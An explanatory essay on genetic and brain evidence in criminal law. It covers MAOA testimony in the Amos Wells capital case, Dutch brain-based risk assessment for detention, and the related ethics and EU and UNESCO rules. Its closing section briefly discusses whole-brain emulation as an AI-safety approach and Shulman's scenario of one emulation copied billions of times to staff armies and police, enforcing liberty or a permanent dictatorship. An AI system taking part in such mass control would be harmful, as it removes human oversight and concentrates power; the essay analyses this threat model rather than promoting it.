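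Bernet testified that Wells had a poorly functioning form of the MAOA gene. He told the jury that 7% of people without this form were later convicted of a violent crime, compared with 32% of those who had it and had suffered moderate maltreatment as children. The second rate is about four and a half times the first. Bernet also said that people like Wells found it harder to control their anger.

According to the Office of the Attorney General of Texas' *Respondent's Brief in Opposition* (2026), Bernet called the percentages "a very rough estimate" when he presented them, and said on cross-examination that the risk factors did not make Wells more likely than not to be violent in the future. But under the judge's definition, the prosecution didn't need to show that violence was more likely than not. In closing, prosecutors called future dangerousness "the easy answer" and told jurors that the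 defense had conceded it through its own experts.

### From a Dutch family to a New Zealand cohort

The MAOA gene contains the instructions for monoamine oxidase A, an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, dopamine and norepinephrine in the brain. The state's brief says people with the low-activity form of the gene have low serotonin, but having less of the enzyme should, if anything, raise serotonin. Interest in a link with violence began in 1993, when the geneticist Han Brunner and colleagues described a Dutch family in which several men had a mutation that left them without the enzyme. The men had mild intellectual disabilities and a history of impulsive aggression, including arson and attempted rape.

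That mutation is extremely rare. Wells had a common variant that reduces the enzyme's activity without eliminating it. Bernet's testimony relied mainly on *Role of Genotype in the Cycle of Violence in Maltreated Children*, a 2002 study of this variant by Avshalom Caspi and colleagues. They analyzed 442 males from a group of 1,037 children in Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had followed since early childhood. More than a third of the 442 had the low-activity variant.

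The gene by itself made little difference to later antisocial behavior, but maltreatment was more strongly linked to such behavior in men with the low-activity form than in those with the high-activity form. Men who had the low-activity form and had been maltreated made up 12% of the group but accounted for 44% of its violent convictions.

Twelve percent of 442 is about 55 men, so Bernet's 32% represents at most about 18 men with a violent conviction. With so few men, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 45%.

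It is also unclear whether Wells belonged in that group. The jury heard that he had often seen domestic violence and that his father had abandoned him. Bernet placed this in the "middle range" of maltreatment, but conceded that under the definition in one prominent study of the gene, Wells had not been maltreated. By that definition, the 32% figure did not apply to him. The jury did not hear that Wells had reportedly been sexually abused as a child, because he had told his lawyers not to present it.

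Bernet said that severely abused children become violent whichever form of the gene they have, so the theory applied only to moderate maltreatment. Some later research supports this. But in the Dunedin data, the difference in antisocial behavior between people with the two forms of the gene was largest among those who had been severely maltreated.

### Failed replications and a favorable meta-analysis

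Twenty-nine scientists and scholars criticized this research in a brief supporting Wells, *Brief of Professors Nita A. Farahany, Steven E. Hyman, Joshua A. Gordon* (Farahany, Hyman and colleagues, 2026). The brief lists four studies from 2005 to 2014 that did not find the effect. One had 1,002 men and another had 4,316, almost ten times as many as Caspi and colleagues analyzed.

They also criticize the candidate-gene method, in which researchers pick one gene in advance and test whether it is linked to a trait. Complex behavior usually reflects thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, so small samples are as much of a problem here as in brain research. The scholars cite a review of studies that, like Caspi's, tested a single gene in combination with an environment. In that review, 96% of the first reports were statistically significant, but only 27% of the replication attempts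 were.

Scientific organizations had lost confidence in candidate-gene studies of behavior before Wells's trial. In 2012 the editor of the journal *Behavior Genetics* wrote that many of the past decade's findings were probably wrong or misleading, and the journal began requiring direct replication or much stronger statistical evidence for new claims. In 2016 a working group of the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended abandoning such studies.

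Bernet acknowledged to the jury that some studies had failed to replicate the finding, but correctly said that meta-analyses supported it. The largest at the time, by Amy Byrd and Stephen Manuck in 2014, covered 27 studies and found that maltreatment predicted antisocial behavior more strongly in males with the low-activity form. The result did not extend to other kinds of childhood adversity, which makes it less relevant to the childhood that Wells's jury heard about. Farahany and colleagues don't mention this meta-analysis.

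Selective publication can also inflate the average in a meta-analysis, so the study of 4,316 men is still strong evidence against the link. However, its participants recalled their childhoods as adults, while the Dunedin researchers recorded much of the maltreatment as the children grew up. Wells's appeal lawyers overstate the case slightly when they call the theory "debunked", but the evidence was much too uncertain to support a precise figure for one man.

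The scholars' argument from genome-wide studies, which search all of a person's DNA for variants linked to a trait, is weaker. These studies usually look for variants that matter on average, so they could miss a gene that matters only in maltreated boys. The one study the scholars describe did test for an interaction with maltreatment and found none in males with the low-activity form. But according to its title, it examined variants implicated by genome-wide research, so it did not search the whole genome itself.

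Courts have also disagreed about the evidence. The judge at Anthony Yepez's trial in New Mexico excluded testimony about the gene, while the Arkansas jury that sentenced Rene Bourassa to life without parole heard it (Death Penalty Information Center, 2026). Both sides in Wells's case cited the Yepez decision. The state emphasized that New Mexico's highest court had accepted as reliable the research linking the gene and maltreatment to antisocial and aggressive behavior. Wells's lawyers responded in the *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (Anders, Wright and colleagues, 2026) that the same court had upheld the exclusion of evidence linking the gene to impulsive violence.

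### Four and a half times what?

Estimating a person's risk of violence requires a base rate as well as a correct relative risk. If one person in 1,000 commits a violent crime, a risk four and a half times as high is still less than half of 1%. At Bernet's base rate of 7%, it is about 32%, so roughly two of every three people with the gene variant and childhood maltreatment would have no violent conviction. At a base rate of 30%, it would be 135%, which is impossible. A ratio from the general population therefore can't simply be applied to a group in which violence is common.

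Wells belonged to such a group. He had repeatedly beaten an earlier girlfriend, Valricia Brooks, and had just been convicted of murder. To estimate his future risk, Bernet would have needed to know how often men with similar records are violent again, and whether this is more common among those with the low-activity gene. He could not have learned either from the Dunedin figures, which give the share of men with at least one violent conviction by the age of 26, not the share of convicted men who offended again.

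Wells's appeal lawyers argue that because he had already committed violence, Bernet's testimony placed him among the 32% and made future violence seem nearly certain. A juror might well have reasoned that way, but it would have been a mistake, because belonging to the 32% only means having been convicted of a violent crime, which the jury already knew about Wells.

The jury's only alternative to death was life without parole, so the relevant base rate was for violence by murderers in prison. Much of Wells's violence had been against girlfriends, whom he would not live with in prison. Prosecutors pointed to an attack on another inmate in jail, while the defense presented testimony that he had otherwise behaved well. The gene could have helped the jury only if it predicted violence in prison better than this record did, and Bernet's figures could not show that.

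### Less blame, more danger

This kind of evidence can make a defendant seem both less to blame and more dangerous. If a gene makes anger hard to control, Wells found it harder than most people to restrain himself, which may lessen his guilt. But he will always have that gene, so he may also be more likely to be violent again. The more strongly the defense links the gene to violence, the less blameworthy and the more dangerous he will seem.

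A biological explanation may excuse past conduct without predicting more of it if the cause can be treated, as when a surgeon removes a tumor that made someone violent or a defendant's temper improves on medication. Wells's lawyers had no such treatment to offer. The order of the Texas questions made his position worse, because jurors could consider mercy only after finding him dangerous.

In a 2016 memo, Wells's trial lawyers acknowledged that the genetic evidence could help the state prove that he would be violent in the future, but they thought it might persuade jurors to spare his life. In closing, they argued that Wells had not controlled his genes, his brain or his environment.

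### Whether the lawyers failed Wells

To show that his lawyers had been constitutionally ineffective, Wells had to prove that they had performed unreasonably and that there was a reasonable probability of a different result without their mistake. Federal courts also had to defer to the lawyers' strategy and to the Texas courts, which had already rejected his claim. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the claim was not debatable enough for a full appeal.

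Wells's appeal lawyers relied partly on *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a lawyer may concede guilt in a death penalty case to gain credibility when asking for mercy. They argued that conceding dangerousness is different because it happens at the sentencing stage, gives the prosecution something it needs for a death sentence, and leaves no later stage at which the defense can benefit.

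They also argued that the theory undermined the best evidence for mercy. A traumatic childhood can be strong mitigating evidence, but Bernet had to describe Wells's childhood as only moderately bad to fit the theory, and prosecutors repeated this to the jury.

The Office of the Attorney General of Texas replied that the lawyers had conceded nothing, because Bernet never said that violence was more likely than not. It said his testimony was one part of a broad case for mercy, in which relatives and mental health experts described an unstable, violent home. It also pointed out that defendants often complain that their lawyers left out double-edged evidence. If presenting such evidence automatically counted as incompetence, lawyers could hardly tell jurors about brain damage or mental illness.

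The state's argument about the result was stronger than its argument about the concession. Jurors knew that Wells had killed a child, choked Brooks until she blacked out and injured a fellow inmate badly enough to send him to the hospital. Wells had also testified that he struggled to control his anger. Jurors would probably have found him dangerous without hearing about the gene, so the defense may have risked little on that question by presenting it.

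But the defense did have something to lose on the question of mercy. The state answered the point about Wells's childhood only in a footnote, saying there was no reason to think that jurors had ignored the other testimony. The *Reply Brief for Petitioner* noted that nothing in the trial lawyers' sworn statements suggested they had considered this risk. This is the strongest criticism of their strategy because it applies even if the jury would have found Wells dangerous anyway.

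Nobody can say with confidence how much the testimony mattered. Wells's lawyers submitted statements from jurors, but the federal district court would not consider them, because evidence rules generally prevent jurors from testifying about their deliberations.

### The argument about race

Wells is Black, and the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, argued in a brief that the testimony risked reinforcing the stereotype that Black men are inherently violent. The organization's *LDF Files Amicus Brief Urging Supreme Court to Hear Case* (2026) notes that Wells's own lawyer called him a "defect" and a "gangster". A defense lawyer also said during the hearing that "young black kids with guns is probably not a good situation."

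The brief relied on *Buck v. Davis*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2017, a few months after Wells's trial. Duane Buck's lawyer had called an expert who testified that being Black made Buck statistically more likely to be violent. The court found the lawyer ineffective. It reasoned that the law punishes people for what they do, not who they are, and that jurors are especially likely to believe damaging evidence when it comes from the defendant's own side.

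The state replied that Bernet never connected the gene to race, and Wells's lawyers accepted that nobody at the trial had made an explicitly racial argument. The state also denied their claim in a lower court that Bernet had used the nickname "warrior gene" in front of the jury. *Buck* is therefore not an exact match. But a juror who already held the stereotype could have taken testimony about an inborn tendency to violence as scientific support for it, without anyone mentioning race.

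The U.S. Supreme Court denied Wells's petition on March 30, 2026, according to the docket for case No. 25-732, *Amos Wells, Petitioner v. Eric Guerrero* (2025). Audacy's *U.S. Supreme Court denies condemned Forest Hills man* reports that the justices gave no reasons. The denial leaves his sentence in place but does not decide whether the lower courts were right.

### Experiments with judges and jurors

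The best-known experiment on whether biological evidence about a defendant lengthens or shortens prison sentences appeared in *Science* in 2012. Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery asked 181 US state trial judges to sentence a fictional man for aggravated battery. All the judges read expert testimony that he was a psychopath, but only some read that his psychopathy had a biological cause, including a low-activity MAOA gene. The average sentence was 13.93 years without the biological explanation and 12.83 years with it.

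The biological evidence therefore reduced the sentence by about 13 months, or 8%. It also raised the share of judges who listed any mitigating factor from 29.7% to 47.8%. But both sentences were well above the roughly nine years that the judges considered normal for the crime, which suggests that the diagnosis of psychopathy lengthened the sentence more than the biological explanation shortened it.

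This is weak evidence about what Wells's jury would do. Aspinwall and colleagues tested professional judges who were setting the length of a sentence, while Wells's jurors had to decide whether he was dangerous and then choose between life and death. The judges also read about the brain as well as the gene, so the reduction can't be credited to MAOA alone.

Johannes Fuss and colleagues ran a similar experiment with German judges in 2015. Genetic and brain evidence led the judges to rate the offender as less responsible but did not shorten the average prison sentence. When the prosecution presented the evidence, 23% of the judges ordered confinement in a psychiatric hospital, compared with about 6% of the judges who were not given the evidence. Such confinement, like compulsory treatment in the Netherlands, can last longer than a prison term.

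In 2014 Paul Appelbaum and Nicholas Scurich gave 250 members of the US public a description of an impulsive killing and asked them to sentence the killer. Wells's lawyers cited the study because people who read that the killer had both a genetic predisposition and an abusive childhood imposed longer sentences. But people who read only about the abuse also imposed longer sentences, and the genetic explanation alone made no significant difference. The study therefore doesn't show that genetic evidence lengthens sentences. It does support the lawyers' broader concern, because participants feared the killer most when his genes were part of the explanation. In 2016 Scurich and Appelbaum published further results in *The Blunt-Edged Sword*, again finding that genetic explanations neither raised nor lowered punishment.

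These results may be mixed partly because a single prison sentence combines opposing motives. Corey Allen, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to separate them in 2019 by asking 330 people to set both a prison term and a period of involuntary hospital treatment. A brain-based explanation of a disorder led to shorter prison terms but longer hospital stays than a psychological explanation of the same disorder. If the study had measured only prison time, the brain-based explanation would have appeared to help the defendant.

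### A year off in Italy

In 2007 Abdelmalek Bayout, an Algerian living in Italy, stabbed to death a man who had mocked him for wearing eye makeup. The trial court accepted that Bayout was mentally ill and sentenced him to nine years and two months, about three years less than he would otherwise have received. For his appeal, the neuroscientists Pietro Pietrini and Giuseppe Sartori examined him and reported abnormalities on a brain scan and variants in five genes linked to violence, including low-activity MAOA. In 2009 the appeals court in Trieste cut his sentence by another year, and the judge said he found the MAOA evidence particularly compelling.

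Pietrini also worked on Wells's case. According to a petition quoted by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, Pietrini's wife, the biologist Silvia Pellegrini, tested the genes of Wells and several relatives, and Pietrini interpreted the results that Bernet relied on.

The genetic evidence in Bayout's case in Italy was no more reliable. Nobody could tell from his genes why he had stabbed someone that day, since a large share of men have the low-activity form of MAOA and never kill anyone. The British geneticist Steve Jones pointed out that about 90% of murderers are men, and asked whether all men should get shorter sentences for having a Y chromosome.

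The legal question in Bayout's case was different. Italian law allows a shorter sentence for someone whose mental disorder greatly reduced their responsibility, and Bayout had received part of that reduction before anyone tested his genes. Wells's jurors had to find that he would probably be violent again, but the judge could take a year off Bayout's sentence for reduced responsibility without such a finding.

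## Using brain measures to decide detention and release

The Texas jury judged only once whether Amos Wells would be violent again, but Dutch courts make a similar judgment every year or two about each offender they have sent to a secure hospital. A patient they keep finding dangerous may never leave. Hospital staff already use checklists to estimate the risk, and researchers in Rotterdam have asked whether brain measures should be added. In criminal cases, brain scans have so far been used mostly to diagnose conditions such as dementia or brain damage.

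### How Dutch courts extend detention

A Dutch court can order compulsory treatment, known as TBS, for someone who had a mental disorder when they committed a serious offense, if the safety of other people requires it. Many patients serve a prison sentence first. The order lasts two years, and the court can then extend it by one or two years at a time, with no upper limit for violent offenses. The hospital advises the court on the risk of a new offense, and independent experts must also report every four years.

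The leading checklist for assessing violence risk is the HCR-20, which covers a patient's history, present condition and future circumstances. The assessor combines the score with clinical judgment. A brain measure would be one more item, and it could determine whether a patient near the threshold for release goes home or spends another year or two in the hospital.

### The focus groups in Rotterdam

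*Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, by Yudith Haveman, Vero Jin and Josanne van Dongen, reports what 16 people thought of the idea. They were four clinicians, four academics, three ethicists, three people with a background in law and ethics, and two people who had been through the system themselves. Fifteen of them met in two groups, of seven and eight, for about two hours each. One of the two who had been through the system asked for a separate interview instead.

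They estimated that brain measures would improve prediction by anywhere from a marginal amount to 10–15%. The top figure came from one clinician, and the study does not specify what the percentage measures. It looks optimistic compared with the small gain from biological measures in the Rotterdam study of young men. Haveman and colleagues cite gains of 5% to 20%, but the upper end probably comes from the Swedish study of 44 patients.

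Haveman and colleagues also call the anterior cingulate a promising region, citing the Rotterdam study among others. In that study, scans of the region did not predict rearrest, but the EEG responses that did help predict it probably arise partly in the anterior cingulate. Haveman and colleagues add that depression, anxiety and addiction can also alter activity in this region, so it is unclear what a judge should conclude from an unusual result.

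Several participants wanted to know what a brain measure would add to simpler tests. One academic said that if it mainly detects impulsivity or poor tolerance of stress, staff can assess those through behavior. Participants agreed that no scan should decide a case by itself, and that someone qualified would have to explain the result. They were more enthusiastic about using brain measures to choose treatments.

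The discussion softened some opinions. One participant with personal experience reported "somewhat less resistance" afterward but still saw many obstacles. This is weak evidence about what patients in general would think, because there were only two such participants and the researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn.

Haveman and colleagues recommend documenting the evidence for a technology before hospitals adopt it, then planning and monitoring its introduction. They want guidelines for these steps, and a new international group, FORNEUROTECH, aims to write them. They also want research on whether the benefits justify the costs and on how Dutch judges handle brain evidence.

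### Barefoot v. Estelle and American civil commitment

American courts have accepted predictions of violence based on much weaker evidence than a checklist. In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. At the sentencing hearing, prosecutors called two psychiatrists who had never examined him and asked them about a hypothetical man with the same history. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute".

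In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that about two out of three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence were wrong. The court still upheld Barefoot's death sentence, and Texas executed him the next year. The majority noted that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and reasoned that cross-examination and opposing experts would help jurors discount bad forecasts.

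Because the ruling allows jurors to hear a forecast from a psychiatrist who never met the defendant, a forecast that adds a brain scan to a tested checklist would probably also be constitutional. Rules of evidence can be stricter. In *Coble v. State* (2010), the highest criminal court in Texas found a psychiatrist's method of forecasting too unreliable to admit, but it upheld the death sentence.

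The closest American equivalent to TBS is civil commitment, which lets about 20 states and the federal government detain some sex offenders after their prison sentences end. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court accepted that this was not a second punishment. The state had to prove that the person had a mental abnormality that made new offenses likely. *Kansas v. Crane* (2002) added that the person must have serious difficulty controlling their behavior. Prosecutors could be tempted to offer the same brain scan as evidence of the abnormality, the lack of control and the risk, but a scan that is useful on one of these points may be worthless on the others.

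A Dutch court makes the treatment order when it sentences the offender, so the person knows from the start that release will depend on risk. An American sex offender may learn near the end of a fixed sentence that the state seeks to keep them confined. In both countries, confinement can last as long as the person remains dangerous, so someone has to predict how long that will be.

### Whether better forecasts would free harmless people

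The main argument for using brain measures is that courts already detain people on the basis of forecasts. In 2012, the philosophers Thomas Nadelhoffer and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and several colleagues, including Kiehl, described how American law relies on predictions of violence in death penalty cases and civil commitment. They asked whether predictions from brain measures would raise any problem that ordinary predictions do not. If they wouldn't, and if they were more accurate, refusing to use them would mean accepting avoidable mistakes. Kiehl and Sinnott-Armstrong also worked on the 2013 rearrest study.

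Mistaken detention is easier to overlook than mistaken release, because a harmless patient who stays locked up has no chance to show that the forecast was wrong. A 1966 Supreme Court ruling, *Baxstrom v. Herold*, helped show how many such patients there could be. It forced New York to move 967 people out of hospitals for the "criminally insane", where the state had held them because it considered them too dangerous for ordinary hospitals. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four years and found that only about a fifth assaulted anyone and about 3% went back to a high-security hospital.

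Tortora and colleagues argue that courts often sanction people wrongly classified as high risk, and that these sanctions are not legitimate. They think courts should be willing to use brain data if it would reduce these errors, but they leave open how accurate a tool has to be. An AUC of about 0.70 is typical now, and whether courts should demand 0.80 or 0.90 is a moral choice.

This argument depends on the scan improving the forecast, and there is little evidence that it does. Even a better forecast might not get anyone released. A hospital could use a better test to release more harmless patients without releasing more dangerous ones, or to detain more dangerous patients without detaining more harmless ones. Hospitals get blamed when a released patient attacks someone, so they may well choose the second. Because serious violence is rare, even a much better test would produce many false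 alarms.

The law professor Christopher Slobogin accepts detention based on risk, but argues that the state should have to prove a greater danger the longer it wants to hold someone. A risk that justified a patient's second year in the hospital might not justify the twentieth. Under this rule, more accurate forecasts would benefit patients as well as the public.

### Held for what they are

Stephen Morse, who criticized the use of brain evidence to excuse psychopaths, has also long objected to preventive detention. In his view, the state may lock people up because they deserve it for a crime, or because a disorder has left them unable to act responsibly. He thinks a responsible person who has served their sentence should go free, even if they are probably dangerous. Brain measures would make it easier to break this rule, because an unusual scan can make a responsible person seem to have such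 a disorder.

The usual reply is that existing tools already count things people did not choose, such as age, sex and childhood abuse, and that TBS patients are not detained for their brains alone because they have also committed a serious offense. A participant in Rotterdam responded to the second point by saying that "if you want to do it fairly, you should actually scan everyone". Another added that everyone would then have to face the consequences. Few people would accept detaining someone with a clean record because of a scan, which suggests that most of us think an offense must be part of the justification for detention, and that risk alone is not enough.

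Morse's objection therefore applies to preventive detention in general, but using a scan strengthens it. Past convictions are for things a patient did. If two patients have the same record and have behaved equally well in the hospital, but one is detained for another year or more because of weak activity in the anterior cingulate, the extra detention isn't based on anything that patient did. Patients can also try to show they have changed by controlling their temper or staying off drugs, but nobody knows how they could improve a brain measure.

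Morse also argues that actions are better evidence than images. If a man's scan suggests poor self-control but he has controlled himself for years on a difficult ward, the court should rely on his conduct. That seems right for traits that staff can observe. It is less convincing for violence that happens only in circumstances a secure hospital prevents, such as drinking or being in a relationship. A marker that worked could give the court new information in those cases, but none of the studies so far has tested one on that problem.

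### Arrest records, race and poverty

Another argument for using brain scans is that they may be less tied to race and poverty than police records are. But a model trained on arrest data can still reproduce the bias in policing, even if the scans are neutral.

Suppose 100 men leave prison for each of two neighborhoods, and 40 in each commit a new crime. Police patrol the first neighborhood more heavily, so they arrest 30 of its men but only 15 in the second. Suppose also that 80 of the men in the first neighborhood and 20 in the second have a brain feature unrelated to crime, perhaps because of differences in diet or pollution. On average, 27 of the 100 men with the feature will be arrested, compared with 18 of the 100 without it. A program trained on these arrests would rate men with the feature as more dangerous, although men with and without it were equally likely to commit a new crime.

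Removing race and address from the data would not fix this, because the feature carries the same information. This proxy would also be harder to notice than a question about where someone lives. Tortora and colleagues expect any brain marker of reoffending to be more common in some groups than in others, and warn that treating people differently because of it could become a "modern phrenology". Researchers can check for this by testing whether the marker predicts equally well in each group, and by using outcomes that depend less on policing. These checks need far larger samples than existing brain studies have.

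### Choosing treatments

The participants in Rotterdam liked the idea of using brain measures for treatment because the same behavior can have different causes. One man may attack people because he misreads them as threatening and another because he cannot stop himself once he is angry. If a scan could tell them apart, staff could treat them differently. Tortora and colleagues suggest that this might let some offenders avoid prison or return to the community sooner, since brain function, unlike a criminal record, can change.

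Haveman and colleagues describe two methods that might alter brain activity directly. One passes a weak electric current through the scalp and has reduced aggression in some studies, including one of forensic patients. The other uses magnetic pulses and has increased empathy in people outside the forensic system. The researchers call for more research before hospitals rely on either method.

A low resting heart rate probably predicts violence without causing it, and treating a marker of that kind would not reduce violence. Before using a brain measure as a target for treatment, researchers would have to show that changing it also changes behavior, which none of the rearrest studies tried to do.

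Participants compared brain stimulation with compulsory medication, which the law permits under certain conditions. Some saw no reason to treat the two differently if they had similar effects. Others feared lasting changes to a patient's character. They agreed that for now hospitals should offer brain stimulation only to volunteers. *The Negative Dimension* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025), the first part of a book on brain-based rehabilitation, covers how the law protects offenders from it. Haveman and colleagues cite arguments that offenders may also have a right to receive brain-based rehabilitation, if it works and would help them be released.

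### Refusing a scan

Everyone in the focus groups thought that staff should obtain consent before scanning someone to assess their risk. But a practitioner said that if a patient refused, the hospital might respect the refusal and then tell the patient that "you cannot be released until we have obtained an expert assessment". Patients who refused the scan would therefore give up the chance to leave.

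Refusing a psychiatric assessment already has consequences in the Netherlands. Defendants sometimes refuse because they fear TBS (court-ordered psychiatric treatment), but courts can impose it anyway. Since 2019, Dutch law has also allowed courts in some cases to obtain the existing medical records of defendants who refuse. A court has to decide with the information it has, and it can't assume that a patient who withholds information is safe.

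Letting patients have a scan privately and submit the result only if it helps them could still put pressure on other patients to submit theirs. If the patients with the best results submitted them, judges would start to suspect that the rest had worse ones. Patients with average results would then have a reason to submit theirs too, and eventually submitting nothing would look like admitting to a bad result. To keep the choice free, the law would have to forbid judges from drawing any conclusion from a missing scan, and they probably could not ignore it completely.

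Participants suggested that an independent committee review the decision for people who can't fully understand the consequences, such as some patients with intellectual disabilities. Haveman and colleagues want staff to explain the disadvantages as well as the benefits, and to record how they interpreted the scan for both the patient and the court.

### Mental privacy

Some participants felt that a brain scan intrudes on the most personal thing someone has. An academic asked why it should trouble people more than things the state already does, such as taking blood from drivers after accidents or investigating a person's whole life for a Dutch psychiatric court report. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has similarly argued that we constantly work out what other people are thinking from their faces and behavior without violating their rights, so it is hard to explain why doing the same with a machine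 would violate a right to mental privacy.

Ryberg's argument is strongest for the measures in the rearrest studies, which reveal much less than a therapist's notes. Nobody can tell what a person is thinking from how strongly their anterior cingulate responds to a mistaken button press. But people would have no control over what a scan reveals, whereas they can usually control their facial expressions to some extent and choose what to tell a psychiatrist.

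Haveman and colleagues distinguish neural data, which describe the brain, from mental data, which are conclusions about what someone thinks, intends or is hiding. They compare neural data to DNA. Better methods can turn neural data into mental data, and participants worried that a scan that seems harmless today might reveal far more when someone reanalyzes it in ten years. Kiehl and colleagues have already done something similar on a small scale by using the 2013 prisoners' structural scans to study brain aging, which can reveal something about a person's health.

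Tortora and colleagues point out that insurers and employers might want the brain data. Deleting scans after each decision would reduce the risk of their obtaining it, but would also prevent researchers from checking whether the forecasts came true.

### Whether a brain label makes risk look fixed

A patient who hears that a scan shows a high risk of violence may conclude that trying to change is pointless. One academic in Rotterdam imagined the patient's reasoning: "I am my brain. My brain does that." Tortora and colleagues cite a Stanford experiment in which researchers told people they had a gene that raised their risk of obesity or reduced their capacity for exercise. The news itself changed how their bodies responded to a meal or exercise.

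That experiment was about genes and health, so it is only indirect evidence about offenders. A "high risk" score on an ordinary checklist could be just as discouraging. Haveman and colleagues argue that stigma should decrease as assessments become more accurate, because fewer people would be mislabeled. But greater accuracy would not help people who are labeled correctly, and the argument supports using scans only if they improve accuracy.

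Judges may also give the label too much weight because brain evidence looks like hard science. A finding that makes a patient seem less to blame can also keep them detained longer, as the experiment with German judges suggested. A judge could easily treat an abnormality as permanent, even though it is unclear whether a measure such as brain age should count as a fixed risk factor, like a past conviction, or a changeable one, like drug use.

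### Compelled scans under European human rights law

The European Convention on Human Rights has no article on brain scans, so lawyers have to apply its general rights. Article 8 protects private life, which includes personal autonomy and control over one's body. But a state may interfere with this right if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary for purposes such as public safety or preventing crime. The legal scholar Sjors Ligthart concludes that a state could therefore sometimes override a person's refusal to be scanned without breaching Article 8. He finds it less clear whether a state could justify interfering with someone's mental integrity, for example by altering their brain activity.

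Article 6 protects the right to silence and the right not to incriminate oneself. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right not to incriminate oneself does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as blood or tissue. By that reasoning, an anatomical scan seems similar to a blood sample. The go/no-go task is closer to answering questions, because it works only if the person chooses to cooperate.

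Nobody can force a person to do the task properly, because they can press the button at random or ruin the images by moving their head. Sedation would keep them still for an anatomical scan, but it would make the intrusion more serious and harder to defend under Article 3, which prohibits degrading treatment. If a scan revealed thoughts, Article 9's protection of freedom of thought would also apply, and lawyers generally regard that freedom as absolute. The European Court appears not to have ruled yet on a compelled brain scan for risk assessment.

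### The EU ban on predicting crime from profiles

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. The European Commission's *Recital 42* justifies the ban on the grounds that people should be judged on their actual behavior. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

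Neither the article nor the recital mentions brain data. The recital's examples of characteristics include nationality, debt and type of car. But *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treats that list as illustrative and adopts the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate characteristics such as a person's health, reliability or behavior. A program that predicts crime from a brain scan fits this definition, so the ban very probably covers programs that use only brain scans. The best-scoring model in the 2015 New Mexico study, for example, used only brain measures.

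The Dutch proposal would probably fall outside the ban because of the word "solely". The scan would be added to a record of convictions and staff observations, and a clinician and a court would make the decision. The Commission requires the additional elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that a developer can't avoid the ban by adding a token question. A conviction for a violent offense should meet that test. The Act also explicitly exempts systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts. But this exception concerns a person's involvement in a criminal activity, which fits a police investigation better than a decision about release.

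A tool that falls outside the ban can still count as high-risk if law enforcement authorities, or bodies acting for them, use it to assess reoffending. The people who oversee it must be able to interpret its output and guard against trusting it too readily. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban itself can cover private bodies legally entrusted with carrying out criminal penalties, which could matter for privately run Dutch hospitals. The high-risk duties are not yet in force, because an amendment described in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* deferred them. They will apply to law enforcement systems from December 2027. None of these rules would apply to a score that staff add up by hand, since that is not an AI system.

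Even an ordinary risk tool can go wrong for some time before anyone notices. The Commission's guidelines cite OxRec, which Dutch probation officers used about 44,000 times a year, as an example of crime prediction. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch justice ministry later told the probation service to fix OxRec or stop using it, after an investigation found that it relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. A tool that included brain scans would cost far more to keep up to date.

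### UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UN News (2025) describes as non-binding guidance on which countries can base their own policies. A summary by the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO says it prohibits open and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology, with particular concern for vulnerable groups such as people with mental health conditions. States should also prevent the use of neurotechnology for social control or for "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states". The recommendation also covers heart rate variability and skin conductance when they are used to infer mental states, so replacing a brain scanner with these cheaper measures would not necessarily avoid its provisions.

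The summary has sections on medicine, consumer products, work and children, but none on courts or prisons. A strict reading of the rule against implicit coercion would forbid making a patient's release depend on a scan. But the recommendation also lets states collect neural data with either explicit consent or "a legal basis", which a parliament could create by passing a law. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) listed power imbalances among the things that can compromise consent, and a hospital that advises on a detained patient's release has great power over that patient.

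The Council of Europe has drafted separate guidelines on neural data that emphasize enforcing existing data protection law and adding specific safeguards where necessary. Non-binding texts like these can influence later legislation. For example, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on artificial intelligence partly inspired the EU's AI Act, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

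## Choosing whose brain to emulate

Someone choosing whose brain to emulate could pick another candidate if the first seemed dangerous, whereas a Dutch court that finds a patient dangerous has to decide what to do with that person. Several writers on emulation have therefore suggested copying only people of good character. Nobody has yet selected anyone this way, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of screening, mainly of prisoners, job applicants and government staff.

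### Who has proposed it

Most of the proposals come from people who worry about the goals advanced AI would have. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents emulation as a way to get software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", without anyone having to program human values into it. The institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) returned to the idea because more people expected human-level AI soon. But the safety of an emulation would depend on whose brain it copied, since murderers such as Brian Dugan have human brains too.

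The choice of whose brain to emulate could matter a great deal because, as Shulman (2010) explains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a government could save one emulation at a particular moment and copy it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. It could replace each copy with a fresh one after working briefly, before the copy's loyalties had time to change. Such a workforce could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Shulman recommends shaping the first emulations through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation", but does not say which traits to select for or how to measure them.

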